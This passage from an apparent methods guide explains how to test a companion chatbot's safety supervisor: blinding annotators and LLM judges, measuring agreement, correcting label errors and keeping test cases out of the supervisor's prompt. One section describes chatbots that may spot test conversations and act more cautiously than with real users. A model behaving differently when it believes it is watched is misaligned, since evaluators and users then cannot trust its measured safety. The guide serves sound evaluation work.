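Annotators may guess correctly more than half the time because the control works, so a score above 50% doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. In the invented comparison, with 40 violations with the control off and 26 with it on, someone who answered "off" after every violation and "on" after every acceptable reply would be right 53.5% of the time. If annotators were right 70% of the time, they must have had other clues. Asking them to explain a few guesses may reveal those clues so that the tester can remove them before the next test, but the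 guesses can't repair existing labels.

Published reports often leave out how blinding was done. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a 2026 review of 52 trials, found that some didn't say how they kept assessors blinded. A chatbot report that only calls its annotators "blind" has the same gap. Readers need to know what the annotators could see, including any warnings.

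### The same reply under two labels

Annotators' guesses about the version show whether they could identify it, but not whether this changed their labels. To measure that, the tester can mark the same reply "supervisor on" for half the annotators and "supervisor off" for the other half, then swap the groups for the next reply. Any consistent difference in labels between the two descriptions must come from the description, because the text is the same. Some of the descriptions are false, so the tester should explain this to the annotators afterwards.

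Suppose 300 ambiguous replies go through this procedure. Annotators find 60 violations when the replies are marked "off" and 45 when the same replies are marked "on". Of the 33 replies that received different labels, 24 were violations only when marked "off" and 9 only when marked "on". If the description made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. The description alone would have lowered the violation rate by 5 points, so an unblinded test that found a 7-point improvement on similar replies would be very weak evidence that the control works.

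The same experiment is easier to run with an LLM judge, because the model can rate the same reply under both descriptions in separate sessions, with no memory of its earlier answer. The tester should also repeat some judgements with nothing changed, to see how often the judge contradicts itself by chance.

CompanionSafe's judge matched only 72% of its own labels when given the guardrail's instructions. Under those instructions, the judge no longer knew the target behaviour and also had to look for all 13 kinds of harm. A proper experiment would change only one piece of information at a time.

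Judges can also pick up information that nobody meant to give them. A file named "baseline_unfiltered", a system prompt left at the top of a transcript, or a chatbot that mentions its own name can reveal the source. Testers should therefore read the exact text the judge receives.

### The chatbot as a participant

Patients can bias a trial too. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patient-reported outcomes were exaggerated by 0.56 standard deviations in trials where patients knew their treatment, compared with trials where they didn't. Similarly, a chatbot may respond differently to a conversation that looks like a test. If its training included many safety tests, it may have learned to be especially careful with text that resembles them, and its score would then overstate how safely it behaves with real users. The score could also understate its safety, if the chatbot treats an artificial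 scenario as fiction and plays along.

Liao and colleagues tried to limit what the chatbot could learn by keeping it "test-blind". They withheld the target behaviour, the category of harm, the scoring criteria and the instructions telling the simulated user to apply pressure.

The simulated user had nearly all of this information, and its messages could reveal the purpose of the test. Each scenario includes a move meant to provoke the target behaviour, such as a request, a sign of dependency or a hint of crisis, and the simulated user keeps returning to it. A real user who mentions a friend's invitation may drop the subject after one message, so a user who raises it in every round and asks each time whether the friend is worth seeing looks much more like a test.

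Longer conversations contain more of these clues, yet most of the chatbots did worse in them. For eight of the ten, the unsafe rate rose at every step from one round to seven. The other two improved between five and seven rounds, but only by 0.1 and 0.5 points, which is too little to mean anything. If recognising the test made the chatbots more cautious, the effect was too weak to outweigh continued pressure. Some may still have recognised the test, and might have behaved even worse if they hadn't.

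Phone-agent experiments by Tang and colleagues show why it matters to withhold the scoring rules from the agent. They ran agents on the same 200 cases twice, once with a prompt describing strict rules about asking the user's permission and once with a prompt describing more permissive rules. When they scored both runs under the permissive rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong side of the decision in 34.0% of cases after the strict prompt and 15.0% after the permissive one. Counting only wrong actions would therefore have suggested a large improvement, but the share of correct actions rose only from 36.0% to 38.5%, because the agent more often did nothing relevant.

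A companion bot under test should have exactly the instructions it has in the product, including the policy against isolating users if the product uses it. If the tester adds that policy only for the test, the results apply to a different system. A prompted supervisor needs the policy to do its job, but it doesn't need to be told that the conversation is a test or how many violations to expect.

One way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to give a separate copy of it a mixture of test conversations and real, donated ones, matched for number of rounds, and ask which are tests. If the copy does no better than chance, the test conversations are probably realistic enough. If it does well, that shows only that the model can tell them apart when asked. It may not detect the difference during an ordinary conversation, or may detect it and behave the same way.

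The other method measures the effect on behaviour. The tester writes two versions of each scenario with the same request and the same risk. In the polished version, the user explains the whole situation in tidy paragraphs and presses for an answer. In the natural version, the details come out gradually, with typing errors and changes of subject. If the companion bot discourages friendships much more often in the natural version, the polished version makes the bot look safer than it is. The bot may have recognised the polished version as a test, or it may have missed a risk that was spread over several untidy messages. Either way, the natural version gives the operator a better estimate of how the bot will treat real users.

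## How far annotators agree on what counts as a violation

Blinding keeps annotators from favouring one version, but they can still disagree about where affection ends and pressure begins. Two blinded annotators can give "I'll be lonely on Saturday" opposite labels. If this happens often, the reference labels and any score calculated from them depend on who did the labelling.

### Agreement beyond chance

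The simplest measure of agreement is the share of conversations that two annotators label the same way. When violations are rare, this measure overstates how well they agree. Two people who each flagged a random tenth of the conversations without reading them would agree on about 82%, because both would label most of them acceptable.

Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

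Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept the same share of violation labels but assigned them at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In two invented cases, a pair of annotators labels 100 conversations and agrees on 90:

| | Half of labels are violations | A tenth of labels are violations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both say violation | 45 | 5 |
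| Only one says violation | 10 | 10 |
| Both say acceptable | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| κ | 0.80 | 0.44 |

When violations are rare, each annotator flags ten conversations, but they agree on only five. The low κ is a real concern because sensitivity is calculated from those conversations. But a reader who sees only "κ = 0.44" can't tell whether the annotators were careless or violations were rare, so the tester should publish the counts as well.

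Fleiss' κ extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's α is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled. It works with missing ratings, and it can give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 5 than to one between 4 and 5.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the annotators. It has several versions, which can give different values for the same scores. If one annotator scores three replies 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, the second is always one point stricter. The ICC for consistency ignores that constant gap and is 1, while the ICC for absolute agreement counts it and is only 0.67.

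In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) calculated both versions of the ICC for LLM judges and human experts, but first averaged each chatbot's scores over 1,000 conversations. A high ICC calculated this way shows that the judges and experts compare whole chatbots similarly. They could still disagree about many individual replies, which matters because a control has to allow or block each one.

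### Two groups of clinicians with very different results

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists rated each reply on eight 5-point scales without knowing which model had written it. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 when pooled over the eight scales. The lowest ICC for any one scale was 0.087, for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clear a reply is about the limits of an AI.

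Clinicians agreed much more closely in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), with an α of 0.77. They were rating simulated conversations for VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide.

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Psychiatrist study | VERA-MH validation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single replies covering many conditions | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns, all about suicide risk |
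| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different specialities | Six clinicians from one company, three per conversation |
| Training | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Scale | Eight 5-point scales | Four categories on each of five dimensions, reached through 30 specific items |
| Spread of labels | On boundaries, one rater gave 92% of replies a 2 | No category above 34% of ratings |
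| Agreement | ICC 0.269, α 0.147 | α 0.77 |

The choice of coefficient doesn't explain the gap. Jafari and colleagues also calculated α for their pooled ratings and got 0.147, so the gap is wider when both studies use α. Their ICC of 0.269 shouldn't be compared directly with the α of 0.77, because the two coefficients give quite different values for the same ratings. On their boundaries scale, for example, the ICC is slightly positive while α is −0.203.

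The α is negative because one psychiatrist scored nearly everything lower than another did, so two ratings of the same reply differed more than two ratings picked at random. The psychiatrists' scores still rose and fell together slightly, as the positive ICC shows. Jafari and colleagues take the negative α to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low, which is true of the psychiatrists' general strictness but not of how they ranked the replies.

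How ratings are spread across categories could matter more. The VERA-MH clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 pairwise comparisons, or 17%. Given how often they used each category, random pairs of ratings would have differed 72% of the time. α is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second (0.235), or about 0.77. If the clinicians had disagreed just as often but put 90% of their ratings in one category and 10% in another, α would have been only 0.06. Some of the psychiatrists' low agreement may come from scores that were concentrated in this way.

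Bunching can't explain all of it. On boundaries, the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and the strictest 2.1. In 163 of the 170 cases where the lenient one gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said they gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and wasn't presented as therapy.

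Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that never mentions being an AI gets "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" for following AI boundaries, whatever the clinician thinks of the omission. In *VERA-MH*, which describes the current version of the test, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) report that splitting the rubric into narrow questions made clinicians more consistent with one another and with the LLM judge.

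The rubric is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap, but nobody has tested this by giving both rubrics to the same raters. The VERA-MH clinicians also shared an employer, and Bentley and colleagues warn that the employer's culture and rules on managing risk may have raised agreement. Narrow questions can also magnify small disagreements. One serious failure is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who differ on a single item can end up at opposite extremes. The most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

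Jafari and colleagues conclude that their psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that more calibration would not have fixed it. The interviews support the first claim for boundaries. The harm scales are harder to interpret because the paper says that 5 is the best score on every scale, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The strictest psychiatrist, who averaged 4.73 for severity of harm, could therefore have thought the replies either nearly harmless or very dangerous.

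Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists who would have scored the same reply differently on another day.

Disagreements about principle are easier to handle in a test of a safety control than Jafari and colleagues suggest, because the test checks whether the control enforces the operator's policy. If the policy says that the bot must identify itself as an AI, annotators can apply that rule even if they think it unnecessary. The psychiatrists' disagreement would still matter a great deal to an operator deciding what the policy should be.

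### What the VERA-MH judge missed

In the VERA-MH validation, the clinicians agreed with one another at an α of 0.77. When Bentley and colleagues added the LLM judge, GPT-4o, as one more rater, α was 0.76, so the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other. The judge reached a higher α, 0.81, against the clinicians' consensus, meaning the rating that at least two of the three chose. This doesn't show that the judge was better than a clinician, because a consensus has less random error than any one person's rating and is therefore easier to agree with.

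Compared with individual clinicians, the judge understated the risk in 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, or 4.5%. In these pairs, the clinician chose "High Potential for Harm" and the judge chose one of the two milder ratings. The 4.5% makes such errors look rare because most of the pairs had no high-harm rating for the judge to understate. Clinicians gave about 323 high-harm ratings, and the judge understated roughly 19% of them.

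Bentley and colleagues tried four models as judges, and the models caught between 77% and 85% of the consensus high-harm ratings. An operator who uses such a judge to label a test set can expect it to miss roughly one in five serious failures.

Agreement also varied with the chatbot under test. With GPT-4o as the judge, α against the consensus was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. This gap is a reason to recheck a judge when the chatbot changes, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-4o is biased towards its own responses, because each figure rests on only 30 conversations and the clinicians also agreed most about GPT-4o.

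### Disagreement that isn't error

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *DICES Dataset* that settling disagreements by majority vote, a common practice that treats the minority as mistaken, can erase real differences in what people consider safe. They recruited 123 people in the US of different ages, sexes and ethnicities to rate the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke bad replies. They then removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they had rushed or given every conversation the same label.

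The company's own safety experts also labelled these conversations, and their labels differed from the majority vote of the public raters in 34% of cases. In nearly all of these, the experts labelled the conversation unsafe while most public raters labelled it safe. A control that matched the public majority perfectly would therefore be only 66% accurate against the experts' labels.

Disagreement this large may partly reflect carelessness, poor task design or unclear conversations. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate these causes from sincere differences.

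Later work suggests that demographic groups explain only part of the variation. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings of the DICES conversations with those of 112 raters. Raters of the same race and gender often varied as much in how closely they agreed with GPT-4 as the full set of raters did. The dataset was too small to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others. A tester who recruits one annotator from each group therefore can't assume that each one represents the group.

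Some of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the raters looked like differences of policy. GPT-4 rated as safe 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter, and the raters apparently objected to a chatbot advising on such things at all. GPT-4 was stricter than the raters about stereotypes and neutral replies to hateful remarks. A clearer policy might remove many of these disagreements.

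With enough annotators, the average label becomes very stable even when individuals disagree. Movva and colleagues found that the median annotator's labels had a correlation of 0.51 with the average of all 112 annotators, while the average of three random annotators had a correlation of 0.72 with it. When they split the annotators into two random halves, the halves' averages had a correlation of 0.95 with each other.

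The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much extra annotators help. If a single annotator's reliability is ρ, the average of *m* annotators has reliability

*m*ρ / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The psychiatrists' pooled ICC of 0.269 implies an ICC of 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists' ratings, which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report. Reaching 0.8 would take 11 psychiatrists overall and 42 for boundaries.

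A stable average isn't necessarily a useful label. If half the psychiatrists insist on an AI disclaimer and give a reply without one a 2, while the other half don't and give it a 4, the average will settle at 3. That score reflects neither group's view, and a developer who tunes a chatbot to it won't know whether to add the disclaimer.

### Agreement under a written policy

Experts can agree very closely when they apply stated rules to stated facts. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guardrails that decide whether an AI agent has permission to act. The annotators compared each case with a written policy, as they would in a chatbot test, though these cases involve agent actions. Each of the 50 scenarios has four versions, in which the action and the policy stay the same but the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund might be allowed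 while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden once the manager has withdrawn it.

Three people with security experience labelled the 200 versions independently. They agreed unanimously on 186, and Fleiss' κ was 0.91.

The explicit policy is the obvious explanation for the high agreement, but Jing and colleagues didn't test a vaguer one. It also helped that the annotators had similar backgrounds and saw all four versions of a scenario together, which made the decisive difference easy to spot. Half the versions were forbidden, which also favours a high κ. If only a tenth had been forbidden, the same 14 split decisions would have given a κ of about 0.74.

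The companion bot's policy can be made somewhat clearer in the same way. Annotators have to guess what violates "Do not encourage isolation", so the policy could instead use "Do not express hurt or disappointment at a user's plans to see other people", which describes behavior they can look for. This wording will still leave more room for disagreement than a refund policy, because a delegation is either active or withdrawn, while a remark can express slight hurt.

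### What wrong labels do to a score

Even fairly accurate annotators can make a good control look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a true violation. The annotators miss 10% of the violations and wrongly label 5% of the acceptable conversations as violations. A perfect control, which flags exactly the 100 true violations, would get these results:

| | Control flags | Control passes | Total |
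|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labelled violation | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Labelled acceptable | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The control appears to catch 90 of 135 violations, a sensitivity of 67%, but all 45 apparent misses are acceptable conversations mislabeled as violations. Two annotators with these error rates who made mistakes independently would agree on about 90% of conversations, with a κ of 0.56. A report could cite that agreement as evidence of good labels and mistakenly attribute the low sensitivity to the control.

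When violations are rare, annotators' false alarms lower a control's apparent sensitivity, just as an accurate control's own false alarms lower its predictive value. A perfect control's apparent sensitivity is the share of the annotators' violation labels that are right. That share would be 95% if half the conversations contained a violation and 15% if 1% did.

Taking the majority label of three annotators greatly reduces labeling errors if the annotators' mistakes are independent. In the 1,000-conversation example, the majority would miss about 3% of violations and mislabel about 0.7% of acceptable conversations. The perfect control's apparent sensitivity would rise from 67% to 94%. A majority vote won't correct a mistake that all three annotators make, perhaps because the policy is ambiguous.

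Label errors can also reverse the ranking of two controls. A control that repeated the annotators' 55 mistakes would score 100% and beat one that judged every case correctly. This could easily happen if the developers trained their control on labels from the same annotators.

### How raising agreement can contaminate the test

Testers usually raise agreement by discussing disputed cases and rewriting the guidelines. *Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of this practice. Starting from the same one-sentence definitions, six pairs of researchers developed their own guidelines for rating chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and how human they sounded.

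Two of the pairs rated 50 replies, discussed their differences, and rated the same 50 again in a new order. They repeated this until their average κ reached 0.7. Their agreement fell when they moved on to 50 new replies, but they needed fewer repeats to raise it again. The other four pairs received new replies every time, and none reached 0.7.

Agreement on replies that two annotators have just discussed partly measures whether they remember the discussion, so their agreement on new replies is a better guide to how they will label the held-out set. Tuning a control to its test cases creates a similar problem.

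The pairs also came to apply different standards. One judged information content by how specific a reply was, while another looked at its length and whether it was correct. Annotators agreed more with their own partners than with the other pair. Lee and colleagues call this "common law" because each group builds up its own precedents, as countries do.

Paid crowd workers who used the written guidelines reproduced some of this divergence. On how human a reply sounded, κ was 0.19 among workers using one pair's guidelines and 0.30 among those using another's, but 0.09 between the two groups. On information content, the values were 0.09, 0.20 and 0.13, so the guidelines made no clear difference there. These were not safety judgements, and only two pairs followed the full procedure. Still, the results show that high agreement within a team doesn't mean another team would choose the same labels.

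For the companion bot, one team might count a remark as pressure only if the bot asks the user to change plans, while another might count any remark in which the bot expresses sadness about the plans. Annotators within each team could agree with a κ of 0.8, yet the same control could look excellent to one team and poor to the other.

Rewriting the guidelines around held-out cases can also leak test information to the supervisor. Suppose the annotators disagree about a held-out conversation in which the bot sighs when the user mentions choir practice, and the team settles the dispute by adding "sighing at the user's plans is a violation" to the policy. If the supervisor is prompted with the same policy, the developers have given it a rule taken from a test case. Freezing the supervisor's prompt prevents this for the current version, but the next version will include the rule and have an unfair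 advantage on that case.

If the team doesn't pass the new rule on, the control will be marked wrong under a standard it was never given. If anyone involved knows the control's verdicts, the new wording may drift towards whichever reading improves the score.

### Labelling a held-out set

A team can avoid most of these problems by doing its arguing on the development set, before anyone labels the held-out cases:

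1. Train the annotators on development conversations and let them discuss every disagreement. Revise the guidelines as often as necessary, then measure agreement on development conversations that nobody has discussed. When it is acceptable, fix the guidelines along with the control.

2. Have at least two annotators, and preferably three, label each held-out conversation independently, without knowing the model or version. Let them mark a case as unclear and give a short reason.

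3. Give each annotator a few of the same conversations again some weeks later. Someone who often contradicts their own earlier labels is probably being careless or finding the cases ambiguous. Someone who is consistent but differs from the others probably reads the policy differently.

4. Calculate agreement before any adjudication, separately for each kind of violation. Publish the counts, the raw agreement and a named coefficient.

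5. Have an adjudicator who doesn't know the control's verdicts settle what can be settled under the fixed guidelines. Keep the original labels, and record every change.

6. Report the control's results on the disputed cases separately.

Jafari and colleagues are sceptical of adjudication because it can produce a false consensus by making an expert give up a defensible position. That risk is real, but many disputes have simpler causes. An annotator may have overlooked a sentence in the thirtieth message, for example, and rereading it will settle the dispute. If the annotators have read everything and still disagree about what the policy means, the adjudicator should leave the case unresolved.

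Jing and colleagues' annotators discussed the 14 versions on which they had disagreed, and this changed three of the majority labels. Two of the 200 versions remained ambiguous because the evidence didn't restate who had issued an approval. The researchers kept the experts' labels for these two but also reported the results without those versions, and their conclusions stayed the same.

In a last invented example, three annotators label 300 companion conversations. They agree unanimously on 260 and split on 40:

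| Annotators' labels | Conversations | Control flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| All say violation | 60 | 54 |
| All say acceptable | 200 | 8 |
| Split | 40 | 22 |

On the clear cases, the control catches 90% of violations and has a false-alarm rate of 4%. Its overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 69% to 93%, depending on how the 40 disputed conversations are settled, and dropping them would hide that range.

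The disputed cases can also show the operator where the policy is unclear. If many of the 40 involve a bot that sounds sad but asks for nothing, the policy probably isn't detailed enough about sadness. The operator can clarify it once the test is over and the cases have moved to the development set. Until then, conversations of this kind are good candidates for human review, since even trained annotators disagree about how the control should handle them.
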